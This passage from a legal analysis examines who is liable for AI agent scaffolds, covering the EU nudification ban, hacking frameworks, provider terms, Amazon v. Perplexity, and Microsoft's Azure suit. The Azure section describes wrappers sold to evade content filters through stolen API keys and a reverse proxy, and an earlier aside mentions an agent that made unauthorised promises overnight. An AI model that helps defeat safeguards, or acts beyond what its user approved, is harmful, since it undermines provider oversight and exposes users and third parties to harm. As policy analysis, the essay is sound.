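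A scaffold author can use *Bernstein* to challenge a law that requires government permission to publish any agent code. Under *Corley*, the same author has a much weaker defence against a rule requiring a confirmation step before an agent sends money, since that rule concerns what the software does. The free-speech argument helps the company in Case B even less, because running an assistant for paying customers is conduct as well as publication.

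### The ban on nudification apps

Legislators can avoid disputes over a developer's intentions by banning a class of tool. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the provisions through even though the Act already had a process for revising its prohibitions.

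Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out the final wording. The ban applies to a provider in either of two situations:

1. Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Generating it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

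A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of generating the material. A business that uses a poorly protected image editor to touch up photographs of houses has not broken the rule, though the editor's provider may have.

A company that sells a wrapper that sends customers' photographs to another company's image model is the provider of an AI system, and it has to comply whether or not the model's maker does. If the wrapper is made to undress people in photographs, it falls under the first condition, and the seller needs a reliable way to establish that whoever is pictured has consented. If it is a general photo editor, the seller must find out whether customers can easily use it to undress people. The model's refusals may be enough if they still work inside the finished product, but a downloadable model may refuse few such requests or none, in which case the seller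 must add safeguards.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists possible measures, including refusal training, input and output filters, abuse detection and a way to report abuse. A wrapper's seller can install most of these without training a model. To be adequate, measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't require significant technical changes. Rewording a refused request is one such attempt, so a seller can't dismiss it as unforeseeable.

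A provider's duties here also depend partly on how much control it keeps after release. A provider that keeps effective control through a website may have to track and report misuse. When someone gets around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The preamble gives open-source releases as an example. A developer who can't recall downloaded copies could still fix the next version. The ban also applies to free systems, but a framework with no image model attached probably doesn't count as a system.

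Many of the best-known services appear to have changed little. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited sites still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. At least two were wrappers that sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has released. The sites relied mainly on warnings and on boxes users ticked to confirm that they had consent, but a user's tick is very poor evidence that the person in the photograph agreed.

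Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a photograph of a real person. None rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The ban protects identifiable people, so processing a picture of an invented person didn't violate it, and the test can't show how a site would treat a picture of a real one. The results are still reason to doubt the safeguards. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog had got seven of nine leading image tools to undress a woman with a plain request. The developer of a commercial wrapper built on one of those seven would struggle to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable.

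The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A wrapper business with a turnover of €500,000 therefore faces at most €35,000, which may not deter an operator who expects to make more than that before anyone acts. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027.

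Britain has created new criminal offences that cover nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on them.

The EU's second condition differs sharply from the American copyright cases. In *Grokster*, the lack of a filter was only supporting evidence of bad intent. Under the AI Act, a provider that does not want anyone to make these images can still break the law by failing to install a filter.

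### Four questions and a penetration-testing framework

These rules differ in what they punish, but most of the outcomes depend on the answers to four questions:

1. **Lawful use.** Does the tool have substantial lawful uses, and does the feature that caused the trouble have any?
2. **Promotion.** Whom did the developer try to attract, and with what promises?
3. **Knowledge.** Did the developer know only that some people misuse such tools, or know about a particular user or crime?
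4. **Continuing control.** What could the developer still do to stop the harm after finding out?

Penetration testers attack a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. AI agents can do much of this work. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were discussing how to use HexStrike AI, a free framework that connects language models to established hacking tools.

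Suppose a developer publishes a similar framework for security teams, and a gang uses it to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. A second developer offers the same framework as a hosted subscription. The hospital sends the second developer logs showing that a customer's account is attacking the hospital's network without permission, but the developer keeps the account open because the customer pays well.

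| Question | Free download | Hosted subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Authorised testing | Authorised testing |
| Promotion | Aimed at security teams | Aimed at security teams |
| Knowledge | Some criminals use such tools | A named account is attacking a particular hospital |
| Continuing control | Future versions only | Can close the account at once |

The developer of the free download has a strong defence in the United States. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* suggest that knowing about criminals in general is not enough, and the developer did nothing for this gang in particular. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention excludes tools supplied for authorised testing. In Britain, prosecutors would have to prove under section 3A that the developer intended criminal use or believed it likely, and the large number of honest users makes that difficult.

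That defence could weaken if the developer adds a feature with little value to testers. A tester needs to show that an intruder could reach patient records, but rarely needs a tool for negotiating with ransom victims. A judge could reasonably treat such a feature as made for crime even if the rest of the framework is legitimate. A feature that defeats another company's guardrails, as in the Azure case, needs similar scrutiny. Promotion can damage the defence just as much, as it did for Huddleston, if the developer advertises an ordinary testing tool to people looking for victims.

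The company selling subscriptions is in serious legal trouble despite having the same lawful product and respectable marketing. It would cite *Cox*, in which an internet provider also kept paying customers after receiving notices about them. But *Cox* is a copyright decision about general internet access, whereas this company's servers are running the attack. A prosecutor could argue that with each further hour of service the company knowingly assists a particular crime, motivated by the subscription fee. In Britain, the company would also struggle to deny that it believed this customer was likely to use its software for crime.

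Both developers could require users to show that they control a network, or have its owner's permission, before the agent attacks it. On the hosted service, the company can enforce that check for every customer. A gang that downloads the free framework can delete the check from the code, so leaving it out is weaker evidence that the framework's developer caused the hospital's loss. The check may still be worth including because it would stop an honest tester who types in the wrong address.

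## What terms of service can and cannot do

A company that hosts agents can close a customer's account because the customer agreed to terms of service that allow it. The company has usually agreed to similar terms with its model provider. A provider can enforce these terms within hours, without going to court. But providers write them mainly to protect themselves, and many of the people involved never agreed to them, including people harmed by agents and some developers of free frameworks.

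### Who has agreed to what

In Case B, the company selling the office assistant accepted the model provider's terms when it opened an API account, and each subscriber accepted the company's terms. A subscriber may have no contract with the provider. If a subscriber uses the assistant to send threats, the provider can act against the company, and the company can act against the subscriber.

To use the free frameworks in Cases A and C, each user opens an account with a provider and gives the framework an API key, a secret code that identifies the account on every call. The contract is between the user and the provider. The framework's author has only granted an open-source licence.

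Providers use *flow-down terms* to reach people like Case B's subscribers. A customer must impose these terms on its own customers. Google, for example, has long required developers who use its APIs to make their end users comply with the law and with Google's terms. If a developer forgets to do this, only the developer has broken a promise to Google, because the end users never made one.

In late 2025, the three largest providers prohibited attempts to defeat their safeguards. OpenAI barred users from bypassing its protective measures, Anthropic barred them from intentionally bypassing guardrails to get harmful output, and Google barred them from circumventing its safety filters. Anthropic made an exception for people it had authorised beforehand, which matters to security testers. The seller in Case D, who advertises a way around a provider's refusals and monitoring, would breach any of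 these rules if they held an account with that provider. The author in Case C would not, because these bans protect the provider's own guardrails and don't require a developer to add a confirmation step before an agent deletes something.

### Nine providers' terms

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms of nine AI coding tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Two researchers independently read fourteen documents in the versions online on 12 February 2026. They sorted the clauses by subject: ownership of inputs and outputs, responsibility for errors and legal claims, what the provider may do with data, and automated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

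Terms of service generally give the user both ownership of the output and responsibility for it. OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the user, who must check the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub makes users of its Copilot assistant responsible for ensuring that its suggestions don't break the law. Anthropic's consumer terms put the risk of Claude's "Actions" on the user and define these to include "software manipulation" and "system interactions", so Anthropic clearly had agents in mind.

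The providers differ more over who pays for losses. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses. Replit requires users to indemnify it for any loss from their use of its platform. Cursor's indemnity covers claims arising from unauthorised use, violations of law and content that users submit. JetBrains' indemnity extends to claims about outputs. Anthropic caps its liability to a consumer at $100 or the amount the consumer has paid, whichever is greater.

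Suppose a programmer has paid a provider $240, and the provider's coding agent wipes the programmer's database, causing a $200,000 loss. Under a liability cap like Anthropic's, the programmer can recover at most $240. Suppose instead that the agent wipes a stranger's database, and the stranger wins $200,000 from the provider. The cap doesn't reduce that award, since the stranger never agreed to it, but an indemnity like Replit's could let the provider reclaim all of it from the programmer. The provider may still end up paying, because consumer law may override some of these clauses and an indemnity from somebody with no money is worth very little.

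OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against certain claims about output, but excludes those who "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A scaffold developer who switches off a filter to make an agent faster could lose this protection. The indemnity mainly concerns intellectual property, so it would not cover a wiped database even if the developer left the filter on.

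Treude objects that these documents treat anything an agent does as the user's own act, however much the agent decided by itself. That approach made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, but it is harder to justify when an agent makes many changes unsupervised. Under such terms, Sebastian Heyneman would be as responsible for the sponsorship his agent promised overnight as if he had typed the email himself. Users are also unlikely to have this in mind, because they often see the terms only when they open an account.

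The study covers the position of people who use finished coding tools better than that of scaffold developers. For Anthropic, it examined the consumer terms and the usage policy, but businesses that build on the API accept separate commercial terms. Its evidence on Amazon's coding tool is also thin, consisting of a 2023 service-level agreement that the findings never quote.

### From a warning to a lawsuit

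A provider that discovers a breach can begin with a warning, which takes almost no effort and lets an honest developer fix the problem. It can also impose a rate limit, a cap on how many calls an account may make in a given time. This slows an agent that is flooding strangers with messages but doesn't change the content of the messages.

Revoking the key stops every call made with it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms. This penalty is severe for a hosted wrapper like the one in Case B, because the key belongs to the company and revoking it would cut off every subscriber, including those who had done nothing wrong. The company therefore has a strong reason to police its customers before the provider does.

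With a free framework, the provider has to find the individual user. Revoking the fraudster's key in Case A would be fairer because everyone else's copy would keep working, but the fraudster could open a new account or rotate between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

Technical blocking targets a kind of software instead of one account. The provider refuses requests that appear to come from a banned tool, and the tool's developer may then disguise them. A lawsuit is slower and much more expensive, but it can reach people who have no account to close, as Microsoft tried to do in the Azure case.

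### Claude subscriptions and OpenClaw

Anthropic charges API customers for the amount of text Claude processes, while subscribers to its Pro and Max plans pay a flat monthly price for use up to certain limits. Many people had connected OpenClaw to their subscriptions, which was far cheaper than paying API prices for an agent that worked all day.

In an email reproduced in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic told subscribers that from 4 April 2026 they could no longer use their subscription limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw" ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they paid separately, and Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to extend the restriction to all outside harnesses within weeks.

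Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. According to The Next Web, some users faced costs up to 50 times what they had been paying. A Max subscriber writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, who admitted to being a demanding user, put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month. That is roughly 4 to 15 times the price of a Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month.

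The arrangements soon changed again. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that from 15 June Anthropic would give subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside tools, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. The $200 credit would last the Forrester writer between four and eight days. The change was more restrictive for Zed's own users because Claude Code run through Zed would no longer draw on their ordinary subscription limits.

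According to Forrester, the reasons given in the email were limited capacity and the priority of Anthropic's core products. I think the dispute was about money and computing power and had very little to do with safety. Anthropic kept serving OpenClaw to anyone who paid separately, so the agent could still take the same actions with the same permissions, at a higher price. If Anthropic had been trying to protect the public from badly secured agents, it would have restricted API customers too.

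That doesn't make the decision unreasonable. A flat price works when most subscribers use the service for only part of the day, and OpenClaw's default settings let a single attempt at a task run for 48 hours. Steinberger had also joined OpenAI, a rival, by the time he complained. But Anthropic's own coding tool, which competes with outside scaffolds, stayed within the subscription. Any effect on safety was incidental. Higher prices may have kept some poorly supervised agents switched off, but they may also have pushed others onto cheaper models with weaker guardrails.

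### Amazon and Comet

Websites also set terms for the agents that visit them. Amazon, for example, requires AI agents in its store to identify themselves. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for users. In a passage of its complaint against Perplexity quoted by the technology blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon says it needs agents to identify themselves so it can ensure they don't put its customers at risk.

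The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity went through most stages of enforcement. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had previously agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, and that Amazon had then noticed Perplexity's Comet there in early August. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegations that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August, that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, and that Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. Amazon sued on 4 November.

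Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and lets some victims sue. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, anybody who lied about their age on a dating site could be committing a crime.

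### When breaking the rules is not hacking

The Supreme Court mostly ruled that reading out in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, someone exceeds authorised access by getting information from a part of the computer that is off limits to them, but not by misusing information they are allowed to see. The Court warned that the broader reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", as quoted in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

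A developer who is innocent of hacking can still be liable for breaching a website's user agreement. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had used automated software to copy public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting data anyone can view is not access without authorisation. LinkedIn then won in the trial court under its user agreement, because hiQ had scraped the site and used fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

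The question is harder for password-protected accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for continuing to use Facebook members' accounts, with the members' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. The trial judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity reasoned similarly. On 9 March 2026 she temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from customers' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if the customers had, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts. The appeals court paused her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

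### Who entered the store?

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Ropes & Gray set out:

1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site.
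4. The browser, on the user's own computer, sends the requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That phrase, which has attracted the most attention, can't have decided the case alone, because the Act also applies to companies, and Perplexity is one. Perplexity was protected because the judges found that someone else's browser made every request. The California statute also covers a person who causes access, and the court rejected that claim too.

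The court ruled narrowly, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it confirmed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with users.

For scaffold developers, the ruling favours software that runs on the user's machine. When OpenClaw browses from its owner's computer, it is in at least as good a position as Comet. The author of a free framework is in a better one, because they send no instructions while it runs. The hosted assistant in Case B could be worse off, because if it logs in to a website from the company's own servers, the company comes much closer to accessing the site itself, as Power Ventures did.

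In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman cites as a comparison a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what agent developers do to help their users, and to treat some developers as the legally relevant actor if their help goes beyond a limit that nobody yet knows. Developers would then face high legal costs and inconsistent rulings.

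Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals judges that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new approach as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. If the disputed statement concerns which computers contacted Amazon, Amazon's accusation could undermine the finding that won Perplexity the appeal.

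Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who tried to shop there through Muse saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon alleged Muse failed to identify itself and apparently stored customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon was able to block the agent without first proving its allegations.

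### The user's exposure

The ruling that cleared Perplexity may expose its users to legal claims. If the user is the one accessing the store, the user is the obvious person to sue for breaking its terms, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring hacking claims against its own customers. He worries that people would need to check whether they have permission to visit every service they use. On the other hand, Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile software.

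The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the appeal, warns that giving website owners too much control could also hinder journalists and researchers. They too use automated tools that work through volunteers' accounts, often to study platforms that might want to exclude them. This is a good argument against making it a crime to break a website's rules. It is weaker against an ordinary contract claim, although the threat of a suit for damages can also stop a small research project.

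Developers can still face legal claims when the contract is with the user. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server) and unfair competition among the claims that remain. A developer who has never accepted a site's terms has a good defense to the breach of contract claim, but not necessarily to the others.

Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, advise developers to have agents identify themselves, respect a site's instructions to automated visitors and pause so that the user can read and accept the site's terms. They warn that if an agent can't make a binding agreement for its user, the site may block the agent or blame its developer. But an agent that stopped at every website's terms would be tiresome, and few users would read them. They also suggest keeping a record of which terms the agent accepted.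 This takes little effort and gives the user a chance to object afterwards.

### People and models outside the contract

Someone who is harmed by an agent but isn't a party to these agreements usually can't sue to enforce them. US courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at factories in several countries sued Wal-Mart over its contracts with their employers, which set labour standards and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect the factories. The Ninth Circuit held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised the workers that it would. A model provider that reserves the right to monitor developers and suspend their accounts could make the same argument against someone defrauded through a developer's agent.

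An injured person who never agreed to the terms can still use them as evidence. A developer who accepted a provider's requirement of human review, then shipped an agent without it, will find it hard to deny knowing about the risk. Breaking a promise to the provider doesn't by itself prove negligence towards someone else, but a jury would probably consider it relevant.

Most framework authors have probably accepted a provider's terms, because they need an account to test their code, but that agreement governs their own use of the model. People who download the framework use their own accounts. The provider might instead sue the author for interference with contract, which requires that the author knew about the users' agreements and deliberately caused users to break them. An ordinary framework that works with any model doesn't come close to meeting that test, but a feature that disguises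 a banned tool so that subscribers can avoid a provider's billing rules might. The provider can also complain to the site that hosts the code, which has its own rules.

Downloadable models weaken the provider's position further. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy, but Meta can't cut off access to a downloaded copy. It would have to identify the user and go to court, and the copy would keep working in the meantime. Some other developers release their weights under licences that don't restrict use. A person who downloads such a model and runs it with the framework in Case A may have no contract that forbids fraud, although the fraud is still a crime. However, large models are expensive to run at home, so many people who choose a downloadable one rent it from a hosting company, which has terms and can close accounts.

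### Providers as private regulators

Model providers have some advantages over governments in policing scaffolds. Most prominent agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a rule adopted by all three would reach most of the market. Providers can also act the same day on what they see in an API call, while the EU's high-risk duties don't take effect for another year.

But those three companies also sell their own agents, so they would be regulating their competitors. The Claude subscription dispute shows how easily a provider can use its control over access to favour its own products, even when it has a respectable reason. Amazon has a similar conflict of interest because it offers its own shopping assistants. A developer who loses access may get no hearing and no independent appeal. And if a provider ignores obvious abuse by a customer who pays well, the victims have no right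 under the contract to make it act.

Providers also can't always tell whether a customer is breaking their terms. The text of a call may show that an agent is attacking a network, but not whether the network's owner authorized the attack. Closer monitoring would reduce honest customers' privacy, and the most determined criminals could avoid it by running downloaded models.

Providers are well suited to stopping an account they can see causing harm, but I would not rely on them to set safety standards for scaffolds. The terms that Treude examined put most of the risk on users, and the bans on bypassing safeguards do nothing about a dangerous default like the one in Case C. A provider could require every hosted product built on its API to get a person's approval before an agent sends money, which would protect strangers as well as the provider. Its competitors would reasonably ask whether its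 own agents had to follow the same rule.

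## Scaffolds sold with guardrail evasion built in

Model providers forbid customers from bypassing their safeguards, but some developers sell wrappers that do this. In Case D, a customer uses such a wrapper to write threats and extort money. The seller can't use the Case A author's defense that the fraudster removed the framework's safeguard, because customers pay the seller to defeat safeguards for them.

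The main American lawsuit over software of this kind is the Azure case, which Microsoft filed in Virginia in December 2024. Microsoft relies partly on a copyright law against breaking digital locks. That law is poorly suited to safety filters, so it may be of little use against a seller whose customers pay for their own access to the model.

### What counts as evasion

Guardrail evasion is a feature built to defeat someone else's guardrail, such as one that supplies users with wording to get past a model's refusal. Users who get a refusal often reword the request themselves until the model answers, but a wrapper that only passes their words along has no evasion feature.

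Providers also let some customers loosen guardrails. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February 2025, describes how this works on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling access to OpenAI's models. Filters check each request and reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate its severity. Customers can adjust these filters, but only those Microsoft has approved get full control. Customers with confidential data can also apply to change the abuse monitoring. An approved company that turns a filter down to study hate speech isn't evading the guardrails, but if it sold that unfiltered access to strangers, it would be helping them avoid Microsoft's approval process.

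A scaffold that merely lacks safeguards is also different from one built to evade them. The default in Case C may have been careless, but the model provider's refusals and filters still worked.

One test for evasion is whether the feature would become pointless if the provider dropped the guardrail. OpenClaw's backup model is not evasion by this test, because it would still be useful whenever the main provider's servers failed. A tool that disguises itself to use a cheap Claude subscription avoids a billing rule, not a guardrail, since the same model would answer the same requests at a higher price. A developer who builds on a downloadable model that somebody else retrained to refuse less has no guardrail left to defeat, though choosing that model may still be careless.

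### The Azure case

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using API keys stolen from several of its customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to generate prohibited images. Microsoft's blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* attributes the thefts to keys that customers had exposed in public. In its complaint, however, Microsoft says it doesn't know how the group obtained all of them.

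The group allegedly used two tools. The first, de3u, was a wrapper for OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, that let users create pictures from text descriptions without writing code. It also had features meant to evade Microsoft's content filters. The second was a reverse proxy, a server that relayed de3u's requests to Azure using the stolen keys and passed the pictures back. According to Microsoft, users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

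In its blog post, Microsoft divides the people involved into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often in several paid tiers; and users. The complaint groups creators and providers together as suppliers. It lists Arian Yadegarnia, Alan Krysiak, Phát Phùng Tấn, Ricky Yuen and an unnamed person in Austria as suppliers, and also accuses seven unnamed users. Three of those users apparently broke in without making anything that violated Microsoft's content rules.

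| Claim | What the defendants allegedly did | Other four suppliers | Yuen | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entered Azure's computers without authorisation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright code, section 1201(a)(1) | Got past measures that control access to Microsoft's software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright code, section 1201(a)(2) | Supplied tools for getting past those measures | Yes | Yes | No |
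| Trademark law | Made or distributed harmful images with Microsoft's name in their data | Yes | No | Four of seven |
| Racketeering law | Ran a group that repeatedly committed fraud | Yes | Yes | Four of seven |
| Trespass to chattels | Burdened Microsoft's computers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interference with contract | Drained the accounts of Microsoft's customers | Yes | No | Yes |

Yuen's position is the closest to that of a scaffold developer whose software other people use. Microsoft alleges that he kept a version of the proxy on GitHub and adapted it to Google's cloud service, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. It doesn't accuse him of entering its own computers. The trafficking claim concerns tools for getting past Microsoft's measures, so code adapted to Google's service leaves a gap in that claim. The blog post lists Yuen as a creator, so Microsoft may believe that others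 adapted his code for Azure, but the complaint doesn't describe how.

Microsoft dropped its claims against another person, an Illinois resident whom the complaint links to an open-source version of the proxy. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Microsoft can sue again. It said it wanted to avoid complications if prosecutors brought criminal charges. It still lists this person as a member of the alleged racketeering group. A trial might have shown how far a developer is responsible for publishing a proxy that other people use with stolen keys. The dismissal doesn't settle that question or show that publishing the code was lawful.

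### The outcome so far

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group used. Microsoft (2025) says in its annual security report that it referred the matter in March 2025 to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no judgment or arrest in this case, although it reports prison sentences in Egypt for members of a phishing group that Microsoft had acted against a month earlier.

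The case will most likely end in a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants never respond. An earlier Microsoft suit in the same court, against two unnamed defendants, ended that way. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction after nobody objected to a magistrate's recommendation. Google has since used a similar approach in New York. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that a judge barred an alleged Chinese crime group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. Orders like these give a provider control of a website or grounds to block an account. They are weak precedents because no defendant appeared to contest the provider's reading of the law.

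### Three ways to break section 1201(a)(2)

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, mainly to stop people breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. Section 1201(a)(1) forbids getting past a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids supplying tools for doing so. As the *Copyright Law of the United States* sets out, a tool is unlawful if it meets any one of three tests:

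1. Its maker designed or produced it *primarily* to get past such a measure.
2. It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from getting past the measure.
3. The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for getting past the measure.

These tests are stricter than the *Sony* rule, under which a video recorder needed only to be capable of substantial lawful uses. They also apply to a "component, or part thereof", so a court could judge the evasion feature separately. The seller in Case D couldn't avoid liability by showing that most of the wrapper is an ordinary writing assistant. Giving the tool away is no defence either. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports a California ruling that providing a circumvention service is enough, even without a sale.

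Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. A supplier who acts wilfully and for profit can also face up to five years in prison for a first offence.

If a safety filter were the right kind of measure, the advertising alone would make the seller in Case D fail at least the third test. A measure qualifies only if it "effectively controls access to a work". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* defines this to mean that gaining access ordinarily requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority.

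### Does a filter control access to a copyrighted work?

Microsoft says the copyrighted work is its own Azure software, including the filtering software, and that its API key system controls access to it. The argument is reasonable for keys, since nobody can use the software without one. But courts disagree about whether using someone else's genuine password counts as circumvention. A New York judge held in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004) that it does not, because the password system works as its owner designed it. A California judge took the opposite view in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010).

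Microsoft also argues that defeating the content filters gave the defendants access to parts of its software they could not otherwise have reached. Three appeals court decisions, all about much simpler products, suggest that this part of its theory is weak.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued the seller of a compatible remote control that got past a code check and activated the opener's software. The Federal Circuit ruled for the seller because homeowners were entitled to use the software in openers they had bought. The court required a reasonable relationship between the access and a right that copyright protects. A customer who pays for a model is also entitled to use it, and writing a threat with it infringes nobody's copyright.

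*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) concerned chips that let cheaper toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. The printers checked each cartridge before running, but anyone who bought a printer could read its software directly from memory. The Sixth Circuit compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door. It also noted that running the software produced a functioning printer rather than a creative work. Customers can't read a hosted model's code this way, but getting past a filter doesn't show them any more of it.

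The most helpful decision for a provider is *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. The game's publisher, Blizzard, used software called Warden to detect and disconnect such programs. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to the live experience of moving through the game's world, though not to the game's code or artwork, which were stored on players' own computers. The court therefore found that MDY had supplied an unlawful tool, and it refused to follow *Chamberlain*'s requirement of a link to copyright infringement.

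Like Warden, a safety filter monitors what a user does and cuts off what the rules forbid. But to win on this basis, a provider would have to show that the reply its filter blocked was itself a copyrighted work. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. People designed the scenes in *World of Warcraft*, but most blocked replies would have no human author because a model generates them, so the provider would probably lose even under *MDY*.

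### What the search-scraping cases add

Two recent lawsuits tested the same definition on SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results. Both were against SerpApi, a small company that sells data copied from those results.

Reddit's case is going ahead in New York. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge found Google's SearchGuard could qualify even though it lets human visitors through, and compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces. By the same reasoning, a filter could qualify even though it lets most requests through. But SearchGuard protected posts that people had written, some by Reddit itself, and Reddit had agreed with Google on how to protect them.

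Google has lost two rulings in its own case against SerpApi. According to PPC Land, the California judge held in July 2026 that SearchGuard can't control access to a copyrighted work when the search results contain none. Where the results did include copyrighted pictures, Google had not shown that the pictures' owners authorised SearchGuard. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge dismissed the remaining claims in November and gave Google 21 days to amend them.

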